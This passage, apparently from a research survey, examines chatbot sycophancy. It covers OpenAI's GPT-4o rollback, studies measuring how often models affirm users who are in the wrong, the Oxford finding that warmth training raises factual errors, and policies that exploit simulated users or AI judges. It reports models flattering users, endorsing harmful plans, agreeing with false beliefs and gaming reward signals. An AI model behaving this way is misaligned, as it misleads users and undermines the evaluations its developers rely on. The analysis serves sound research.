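The researchers counted only conversations with at most 100 messages, because a few enormous conversations make an average unstable. This is statistically sensible, but it excludes the heaviest users, for whom constant chatting is most likely to be a problem. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% (about 6,400) had more than 500. The app limited non-paying users to 70 messages a day, so the company had a commercial reason to want people to reach that limit.

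### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

ChatGPT is a much larger example, and feedback from its users did help to train the model. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the April 2025 update, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded that the model's behaviour was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

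According to OpenAI, as well as complimenting users too much, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. For example, if a user wanted to tell her sister not to come to the wedding, the model might have encouraged her to do it.

OpenAI trains these models by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The reward combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

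This could happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose a tactful question about the sister scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the signal learned from users' clicks, while "You're right, she has never cared" scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of primary signal and user feedback | Tactful question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

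The reply that agrees with the user scores higher overall once user feedback has more than a third of the weight. Below that, user feedback still favors that reply, but not by enough to change which one scores higher, so a small test might not reveal the problem.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment. It didn't report training the same model without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that data contributed. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The company's first account describes user feedback as an established part of training, so the thumbs data wasn't the first use of it.

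### Why the tests passed

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results were generally good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Neither category includes ordinary personal conflicts, such as a user's anger at her sister.

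OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with users' reactions to the older version. These A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. People seemed to like the new model. But training had rewarded some of the same reactions, so the tests were unlikely to reveal that it had rewarded the wrong behavior. PPDPP's evaluation had a similar weakness, because the same judge supplied the training reward and counted the successes.

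The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said the GPT-4o update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive numbers, and it released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

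OpenAI then announced changes to its release process:

- Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can now block a launch, even if the A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
- The impressions of expert testers carry more weight, and some updates get an additional trial with volunteers.
- The company announces even small updates and describes their known limitations.

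These changes address this failure quite well, especially the first. But they are promises from May 2025, and neither account shows how a later model performed under them. OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities. That could help people who find flattery irritating, but it would also let people who enjoy constant agreement choose more of it.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

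Outside researchers have measured the behaviour that OpenAI missed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts. They counted how often a model explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do:

endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + disapproving replies)

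| Prompts | Number | Human rate | Average model rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48 above the human rate |
| Reddit posts whose writers the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

The paper's headline finding, that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, is easy to misread. Its chart for advice requests labels the results as differences from the human rate of 39%, so the gap of 48 is probably in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. A relative increase of 48% would put them at only 58%.

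The rates also count only replies with an explicit verdict, which a typical model gave to just 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The researchers excluded replies that were neutral or only implied approval, so a rate of 87% wouldn't mean that 87% of all replies endorsed the user. According to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), other ways of counting gave the same pattern.

The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote. Every error a model made would therefore favour the user, so even random errors would look sycophantic, though 51% is still a high error rate. The models also had to answer with only a verdict, so the test measures their judgement rather than how tactfully they would have expressed it.

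The biologist Shaoshuai Meng objected in a letter to *Science* that online commenters may not represent ordinary social life (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). People flatter one another too, and a friend of the woman with the forgetful sister would probably be slower to criticize her than a stranger on Reddit. Cheng and colleagues agree in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that no single human comparison is right for a system that people use as an adviser, an assistant and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because many people expect an AI to be neutral. That standard seems fair for advice but less obviously right for comfort.

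The preprint names the models tested, which include GPT-5, a Claude model, a Gemini model, DeepSeek-V3 (which played RLVER's simulated users) and a version of Qwen2.5-7B (the model that RLVER trained). The tests ran from March to August 2025, so the averages are for an earlier generation of chatbots. GPT-5 came out after the April episode, yet the researchers list two of its replies as examples of sycophancy. In one, a user plans to make someone wait for a video call without giving a reason, and GPT-5 calls this a boundary and offers ways to phrase it. Two examples aren't enough to show whether GPT-5 was more or less sycophantic than its predecessor.

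### What affirmation did to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being a Reddit poster whom the community had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticized the poster's actions. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

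Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table shows how ratings after affirmation differed from ratings after criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
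| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where the difference in willingness to repair was about half a point on a seven-point scale. When people wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

Neither a warm tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to either judgement. The result for tone is encouraging for supportive chatbots, because it suggests that saying "That must hurt" needn't make the woman surer that she is right, as long as the reply doesn't also approve of what she did.

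One possible reason for the effect is that the affirming chatbot directed attention away from the other person. The preprint found that, in the live chats, this chatbot invited the participant to consider the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the critical chatbot did.

Participants still preferred the affirming model. In the live chats, they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also didn't seem to notice its bias. When describing their impressions, 7% of those who had talked to the affirming model called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical model. Stanford University (2026) suggests that the neutral language of many replies helps to hide the bias. For example, one model was asked about a user who had pretended to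 his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. It wrote that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

These experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't separate how much affirmation hardened people's views from how much criticism softened them. The researchers also deliberately asked participants in the live chats for ambiguous conflicts, so it's unclear how many of them should have apologized. Finally, they measured intentions immediately afterwards, not whether anyone later reconciled.

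### From preference to trained behaviour

Cheng and colleagues argue that training has probably made models more affirming already, because companies optimize them for immediate satisfaction and affirmation increases satisfaction. Meng's letter likewise calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of rewards based on user preference. But the experiments involved no training. A 9% preference for affirmation might be too weak to matter in training, or the rest of the reward might cancel it out.

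A rough calculation suggests that the effect is strong enough to matter. In the live chats, the affirming model scored 0.46 points higher on the seven-point quality scale, and the published confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. Assuming roughly normal ratings, a random participant who talked to the affirming model would give a higher rating than a random participant from the other group about 59% of the time. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn a score gap of about 0.36, because the logistic function of 0.36 is 0.59.

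Suppose that training maximizes this score, and that the only restraint is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy then changes the odds of affirming according to

new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / penalty weight)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of exp(3.6), or about 37. A model that affirmed users half the time would go on to affirm them about 97% of the time. A slight preference among users can therefore produce a model that almost always agrees with them.

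The calculation depends on which reply the affirming one is compared with. The participants' alternative was a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as "morally unacceptable", and it is almost surprising that they rated it only 9% lower. A tactful reply that acknowledged the hurt before raising the sister's side might have scored as well as agreement, in which case training would have had no preference to amplify. The calculation also depends on the other signals in the reward. If they scored the honest reply higher by more than 0.36, training would push the model towards honesty, which fits OpenAI's account of what its primary signal had been doing. Ordinary feedback is also less systematic than a survey, since only some users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down and they are reacting to a single reply.

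The GPT-4o episode is the best public evidence that rewarding a model for what users prefer changes how it behaves. OpenAI added a reward from real users, and the model became more sycophantic. Williams and colleagues found the same effect with simulated approval, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. User feedback may also have amplified an existing tendency. The GPT-4o version in the audit dated from November 2024, months before the update, and the researchers easily found posts on which it sided with a writer the community had condemned.

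The evidence about engagement is weaker. Chai measured whether people came back but not whether the chatbot affirmed them. Cheng and colleagues did vary affirmation, but they only asked people whether they would come back. Together, these results make it plausible that rewarding retention favours affirmation. Rewarding longer conversations could have a different effect, because the woman might write more messages to a chatbot that disagreed with her than to one that immediately told her she was right.

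After the rollback, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people come to regret. If the woman cancels her sister's invitation and is miserable at the wedding, a rating collected a month later might reflect that. But if she never speaks to her sister again and still believes she was right, she may be as satisfied with the chatbot as she was on the first day.

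## What training for warmth does to accuracy: the Oxford experiment

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) at the University of Oxford counted the factual mistakes five language models made before and after being trained to be warmer. Questions of fact have right answers, so researchers can count a model's mistakes. This is hard to do when a chatbot agrees with someone about a family quarrel, because nobody has the right answer.

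The Oxford experiment used supervised fine-tuning (imitation), not reinforcement learning. No judge or user scored the models' replies during training, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rewards like RLVER's.

### How five models learned to sound warmer

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues selected 1,617 of them, balanced across factual questions, creative writing, code, advice, refusals and other requests. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies in them. It was instructed to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, say "we", and validate the user's feelings, but to keep every factual detail, according to an earlier preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

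The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o sometimes softened a correction while making the tone warmer, the models would have learned to do the same.

The Oxford researchers trained five models from 2024: two Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, a Qwen model (32 billion parameters), and GPT-4o.

The researchers measured warmth with a score called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a small language model, to estimate how probable a reply is after words such as "My friend said" and after words such as "The stranger said". The more probable the reply is after the friend wording relative to the stranger wording, the higher the score. Scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes.

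SocioT Warmth may not capture empathy well. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, had people rate replies for empathy. When replies were compared in pairs, the score agreed with people about which was more empathetic in only 31% of the pairs, worse than guessing. But Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate their models' replies, and the raters found the retrained models warmer.

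### How they counted mistakes

The questions came from four existing tests: 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams), and all 125 from Disinfo (conspiracy theories and other false claims). The researchers reworded the medical cases as questions about a relative.

Each question had 18 versions. It appeared alone or with one of eight kinds of personal remark, which expressed an emotion, an attitude toward the chatbot, or how much was at stake. Each of these nine versions appeared with and without a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

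GPT-4o graded the replies, and the researchers compared its grades with human annotations on 235 of them. They left out refusals, except on Disinfo, where refusing counted as correct. The main analysis covers 439,792 responses. (Ten models answering 1,625 questions in 18 versions would give only 292,500, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

### More errors, especially with sad users

The original models were wrong 4 to 35% of the time, depending on the test. After warmth training, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) reports "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a relative increase. If a model is wrong 20% of the time,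 10% more mistakes raises its error rate to 22%, while a rise of 10 percentage points raises it to 30%.

The gap between the warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An emotion (average of three) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
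| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness didn't change the gap significantly, so the effect depended on which emotion the user expressed. Sadness had the largest effect of any remark, which matters because emotional support is meant for sad users.

Ibrahim and colleagues also report that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. Some of the 11 extra points in the table are mistakes that the warm models would have made without the false belief. In the analysis that produced the false-belief figures, the gap was already 6.8 points when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so the false belief added only about 4 points. Agreement with the user can't explain the other 6.8. In one example from the Oxford Internet Institute, a user asks whether the moon landings were authentic without suggesting an answer,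 and the warm model still replies that there are "lots of differing opinions".

These tests use questions with clear answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues expect that more intimate conversations could show larger effects. They mention early evidence that their warm models also affirmed users too often when giving personal advice. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that when models responded directly to users' personal disclosures, they left out 27.7% (Claude) to 46.3% (Llama) of the criticisms they had made when evaluating the same actions independently. The study did not test warmth training, but it suggests that the problem extends beyond trivia.

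### What the controls rule out

The warm models' extra mistakes don't seem to come from general damage done by training. The models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so their safety training seemed intact.

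The models trained for warmth wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

A third control tested whether any retraining on these conversations would reduce accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a cold style, brief and without emotion, then trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This is good evidence that the conversations or the training procedure alone did not cause the warm models' loss of accuracy. But cold replies are also more direct, which might improve accuracy enough to hide some of the harm from retraining.

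Finally, the researchers left the same three models unchanged and instructed them to be warm. Accuracy often fell too, by up to 14 points for Qwen when users stated false beliefs, though less consistently than after training. Forgetting can't explain these drops, since instructions don't alter a model's weights.

### The objection that warmth isn't to blame

Shi and colleagues argue that the experiment needed another control, a model trained on the same conversations with their original replies. They built a larger ShareGPT dataset of 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about eight billion parameters on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

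| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7 | −6 |
| TriviaQA | −7 | −7 |
| MedQA | −5 | −5 |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | −3 | +5 |

The models trained on ordinary replies lost about as much accuracy as the warm ones, or more. The warm models also scored about a point higher on a five-point test of counselling replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that the accuracy loss comes from training on conversations that don't resemble the test questions.

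This is a serious challenge, but it is hard to reconcile with the results for the cold models, which were trained on ShareGPT conversations and mostly lost no accuracy. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as much data and only small models, which may forget more easily. Neither team trained the same models on cold, ordinary and warm replies, which would help settle the question.

Their own tests of instructions also partly support the Oxford result. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in everything reduced its TriviaQA score from 73% to 62% but raised its honesty on MASK from 12% to 44%.

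They also did not find the effect of emotion that Ibrahim and colleagues report. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to factual questions and tested two original models and four retrained ones. All six became more honest on MASK and slightly less likely to side with the user. Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six. The original Llama model's score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes answered medical questions by suggesting crisis services.

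### Would an empathy reward have the same effect?

Suppose the woman in the earlier example has a cold three days before her wedding, and she is miserable and believes antibiotics will cure it. One reply comforts her and agrees, while another comforts her just as kindly but explains that antibiotics don't work on colds. If both replies get a reward of 0.8, whether from an empathy judge or from her emotion score, the reward doesn't push the policy toward either one, and training on it needn't make the policy less accurate. If the first gets 0.9 while the second stays at 0.8, training makes the policy more likely to give the false answer.

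*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the general result that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward replies. This may happen when the reward is an empathy score, because *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found a consistent link between sycophancy and perceived empathy. But a link between these two impressions doesn't show that a judge would prefer a false answer to an equally kind true one.

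A convincing experiment would train one policy with an empathy or emotion reward and another on the same conversations with a reward that ignores warmth. It would then test both with distressed users who state false beliefs. Wang and colleagues report small changes for RLVER on mathematics and code, but those results can't replace this test because the Oxford models also scored normally on mathematics.

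*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in RLVER's environment, in runs where 0 to 50% of the simulated users wanted validation. It then tested the models on SycophancyEval, which checks whether a model changes a factual answer to suit the user and has a version with emotional messages. The trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original, but a Llama model trained with 50% validation-seekers became 6 points more sycophantic on one part of the test.

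The same training had a much larger effect on judgements of blame. After training, the models were 6 to 25 points more likely to clear Reddit posters whom the community had found at fault. The Qwen model's rate didn't change when it was trained without validation-seekers. Asking for honesty hardly helped. The rate rose by 11 points for posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 for those who didn't ask.

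So this emotion reward seems to have taught the policy to excuse people without making it much more willing to accept false claims. One likely reason is that RLVER's simulated users mostly discuss quarrels and disappointments, so the policy gets little practice at accepting or correcting factual claims. If simulated users felt better when told that antibiotics cure colds, training might make the policy more willing to endorse such claims.

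Shi and colleagues tested a judge-scored reward by training the same Qwen model with the method from *PERM*. Its counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its score fell from 35% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 26% to 20% for honesty on MASK, but stayed at 77% on TruthfulQA. The MASK drop is only seven or eight of the 125 questions, and they ran the training only once, without a control trained on a different reward.

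Their sycophancy test couldn't have detected much harm. The original model avoided siding with the user in only 3.6% of cases, and the trained one in 3.1%, so there was almost no room to get worse. They also didn't test the trained model with emotional messages. The two studies give some reason to worry about lost knowledge, but little evidence so far that empathy rewards make models agree with false claims.

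### Keeping warmth and accuracy together

A model can be warm in tone and still correct someone, so the trade-off needn't be unavoidable. Shi and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions made a large difference. These are their results for the Llama model with eight billion parameters:

| Instruction | Counselling score (1 to 5) | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Didn't side with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
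| Be direct and unemotional | 3.47 | 74% | 55% | 3.7% |
| Be warm in everything | 4.67 | 58% | 43% | 5.0% |
| Put accuracy first, warmth second | 3.78 | 80% | 59% | 22.8% |
| Be warm, with rules against sycophancy | 3.77 | 80% | 61% | 14.8% |

The last two instructions beat the first on every measure here, so the model gained some warmth without losing accuracy. But they raised counselling quality only about a quarter as much as unrestricted warmth did, and the model still sided with users most of the time.

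Shi and colleagues also trained models to vary their tone by subject. The 4,803 training examples used direct replies for mathematics and law, firm ones for correcting users, professional ones for medical questions, and warm ones for emotional support. The Llama model sided with users slightly less often (90% instead of 96%) and its counselling score rose by 0.10, but its TruthfulQA score fell by 3 points and its MASK honesty score by 8. Each example's tone depended on its source dataset, but a message can belong to two categories at once, like the one from the woman with the cold, who needs both comfort and a medical correction.

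Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. For emotional support, a combined reward like that of the booking system LUSTER would need at least some training conversations to include factual claims with known answers. The judge in the *PERM* reward rates accuracy, but isn't given a correct answer to compare with.

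Evaluations also need to score warmth and accuracy separately, or a model could pass by becoming cold. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) does this with 500 scenarios in which a simulated user keeps pressing the model over five replies. One score measures whether the model's judgements follow the evidence, and the other measures whether it acknowledges the user's feelings accurately and respects their choices. For example, if friends have humiliated a user for believing that the earth is flat, the model should say that the earth is round and acknowledge that being humiliated hurts.

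Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure, and they became cold and dismissive when instructed to prioritize accuracy. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one, so the scenarios are harder than a random sample. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail this way in ordinary conversations, but they suggest that telling a model to be accurate isn't enough to make it correct people kindly.

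## Whether the gains carry over to other simulators and to people

A policy trained with one simulated user can raise its reward by learning to support people or by learning what works only on that simulator. The training score doesn't distinguish between the two. The easiest first check is to test the policy with a different model playing the user. Tests with people would be more informative, but far fewer exist.

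### A different model plays the user

Zhu and colleagues trained their EIBench policies with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, then tested them with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from another company. A score of 0 means the user ended where they began, and +100 means a realistic success.

| Policy | Qwen3-Max as user (as in training) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | −22.4 | −23.7 |
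| Qwen3-8B after training | +22.4 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | +28.7 | +18.9 |

The smaller model gained 44.8 points with the training simulator and 40.3 with the new one, so about 90% of its improvement carried over. The larger model gained 25.3 points with the training simulator and 13.1 with the new one, so only about half carried over. The larger model was much better before training, so perhaps it had fewer basic mistakes to correct and a larger share of its gain came from adapting to Qwen3-Max.

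The trained policies scored lower with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulated user than with Qwen3-Max because they had learned some things that raised their scores only with Qwen3-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro isn't a harsher user in general, since nine of the 13 models on the EIBench leaderboard, excluding the simulators' own models, scored higher with it than with Qwen3-Max.

The improvement over the starting models is fairly secure, but whether a small trained model can beat the best commercial ones depends on which model plays the user. With Qwen3-Max as the user, the trained 32B model beat all 15 models on the leaderboard, and the 8B model would have come second, just behind Claude Sonnet 4.6. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, they would have come eighth and tenth.

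With the new simulator, the 8B model lost 9.1 points on Support scenes and 8.2 on Charm scenes, where it has to build rapport with a stranger. The published averages imply that it lost only about 3.4 points on the other two types, where it has to hold a boundary or repair trust after a mistake. Zhu and colleagues suggest that simulators differ more in how they respond to warmth and comfort than to concrete behaviour such as acknowledging a mistake. This is a drawback for emotional support, which mainly involves comforting people. Still, the model's Support score would be about +34 with the new simulator, far above its score before training.

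Longer replies don't explain the gains. The untrained 8B model's replies grew from an average of 78 characters in the first turn to 161 in the eighth. After training, its replies were longest in the third turn, at 130 characters, and then became shorter.

But this test changed only the language model behind the simulator. The character profiles and the definitions of success and failure stayed the same. If a profile describes someone who wants a friend to take their side, both simulators may reward taking sides. The same limit applies to MICA, whose researchers changed the simulator between training and testing but kept the same framework for describing users' needs.

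### Other benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues also tested their policies on SAGE, the framework behind RLVER's simulated users. The 8B model's score rose from 16.3 to 28.7 and the 32B model's from 27.5 to 39.6. Wang and colleagues, who trained on SAGE's simulator, had raised a model of similar size to the 8B from 13.3 to 79.2. Zhu's 8B model, which wasn't trained on that simulator, started three points higher but gained less than a fifth as much.

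It is tempting to conclude that most of RLVER's gain is specific to its simulator. The two experiments differ in other ways, however:

| | RLVER | EIBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
| Training scenarios | 500, all built around SAGE's eight hidden wishes | 2,009, of which 506 are Support scenes |
| Simulated user in training | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-Max |
| Simulated user in the SAGE test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
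| Algorithm | PPO for the best result | A version of GRPO with turn rewards |

The algorithm probably isn't the main reason, because RLVER's GRPO versions also reached 68.3 and 72.0. The mix of scenarios could matter more, since three quarters of EIBench's training was on refusing demands, apologizing and making friends, which may be of little use with someone who wants to talk about a bad week.

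A policy can also do well with SAGE's kind of user without having trained on one. CARE learned from a judge's rubrics and reached 91.41 on SentientBench, higher than RLVER's best score. The scores come from different papers, and changing the simulator can move scores on this benchmark by almost 20 points, so their exact order is unreliable. But CARE's result weakens the argument that a policy must fit the simulator to score high on SentientBench. A more direct test would be to run RLVER's policy on EIBench. If it improved much less there than on SAGE, that would strengthen the case that the gain is specific to the simulator.

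On EQBench3, a broader test of social reasoning judged by Claude Opus 4.6, the 8B model's rubric score rose from 73.5 to 80.1 and the 32B model's from 74.3 to 84.5. This test differs more from the training setup than the others do, because the judge, format and scenarios are all different. Zhu and colleagues took the scores for the untrained models from the benchmark's public records.

The summary of the EIBench paper describes the 8B model's gain on EQBench3 as 20.9%. This is a rise from 745 to 901 in Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses against other models. The 156-point difference is meaningful, but the percentage sounds more impressive than it should because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predicted wins and losses unchanged, but the same gain would then be 8.9%.

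### Users who are hard to help

Simulated users may be too easy to help, even when a different model plays them. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) argues that they often are, because they disclose their problems clearly, respond constructively and accept help within a few turns. Tests with such users can make a supportive chatbot look better than it is.

To find out what difficult users do, the researchers had experts play worst-case seekers, rate the conversations and discuss them in interviews. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* lists six recurring patterns:

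- signs of serious risk
- minimal or vague answers
- rejecting or challenging the help
- withholding important information or avoiding the main issue
- intense or unstable emotions
- rigid, absolute or extremely negative interpretations

RLVER's stricter simulated user covers parts of the third and fourth patterns, and the best policy scored about 20 points lower with it. The last pattern is especially relevant to reflexive validation. If the woman whose sister forgot her birthday insists that nobody has ever cared about her, agreeing with her may be the quickest way to a pleasant conversation. The experts' list describes what makes her hard to help, but it doesn't specify whether agreeing with her counts as success, so a simulator needs a separate rule for that.

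*Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER's policies in six types of adversarial conversation, with users who deny what happened, escalate, or press the chatbot for unconditional validation. It ran 480 conversations, 60 for each of eight conditions. RLVER's policy trained using PPO with thinking averaged 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size.

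The result is good evidence that the policy can still be of some help when users are uncooperative. None of its 60 conversations collapsed, although the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. But the untrained model's score is surprisingly high, given that the model RLVER started from scored 13.3 out of 100 on RLVER's own benchmark. If the two scales are comparable, the adversarial users were much easier to satisfy than the ordinary ones.

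The benchmark penalizes formulaic replies, but that penalty doesn't necessarily apply to replies that give in to the user. When a user presses for unconditional validation, a policy might grant it in a thoughtful, personal message. A test of resistance would have to score that message as a failure even if the user was delighted.

S K and colleagues also measured how well a policy tracks the user's emotional state separately from how well it improves that state. RLVER's policy was no better at tracking than the untrained model (p = 0.650), though it detected the user's hidden intention 47% more often. They describe this as a gap between what the policy achieves and what its output shows about the user's state. They limit the finding to this family of simulators and say it is not evidence of clinical readiness.

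### Where AI judges agree with experts

All the results so far depend on a language model's ratings of conversations. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared such ratings with those of experts and crowdworkers, using several sets of conversations and rating schemes. The models were generally reliable on the qualities that experts rated consistently, and they were much more reliable than crowdworkers. Experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour and less about subjective qualities.

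This supports some rewards more than others. Experts can see in the text whether a reply asks about the person's experience, so an AI judge's score for that is likely to be fairly sound. A score for "depth of empathy" is more doubtful. Where experts disagree with one another, developers have no agreed standard to check the judge against, and a policy trained on the judge's score may be learning one reader's taste. The EIBench results are consistent with this, since the trained policy's score changed most between simulators on comfort and rapport.

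Agreement with experts on existing conversations also doesn't guarantee that a judge will stay reliable during training. NatureSelect's human-likeness judge did well on an ordinary test set, but the policy still learned to exploit its errors.

### People who play the user

Zhu and colleagues ran the largest human comparison connected with these simulators. Each annotator read a simulated user's profile, played that person in simultaneous conversations with two anonymous models, and then chose the model that had handled the situation better. Annotators judged this partly by how the conversation had felt from the user's side and partly by the goal of the scene, such as calming an angry customer or keeping a boundary.

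The researchers kept 42 annotators whose choices in a trial round had matched the experts' more than 70% of the time. They collected 4,416 comparisons among the 15 leaderboard models, at least 450 per model, and converted the results into Elo ratings. Selecting annotators this way should reduce careless answers, but it also favours people who share the experts' views.

The human ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from Qwen3-Max and 0.70 with the one from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two simulators' rankings were more closely correlated with each other, at 0.93, so the simulators share some preferences that people don't. All three correlations leave out the simulators' own models, because each simulator favoured itself.

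Part of the agreement comes from two weak models, the untrained Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, which came second to last and last in all three rankings. Without them, the correlations recalculated from the published ranks are about 0.71 for Qwen3-Max and 0.52 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The simulators are good at telling a poor supporter from a competent one, but less reliable for choosing among competent ones.

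| Model | Rank with Qwen3-Max | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

After reading some of the conversations, Zhu and colleagues suggest that people noticed the role a model took. The Gemini models often used phrases like "let's figure this out together", while Claude tended to speak as an outside helper. Kimi sometimes included its inner monologue in a reply, which several annotators found unnatural. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and nobody tested them by changing only the phrasing. The differences among the best models are modest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 1616 and Claude's of 1548 imply that people would choose Gemini over Claude about 60% of the time.

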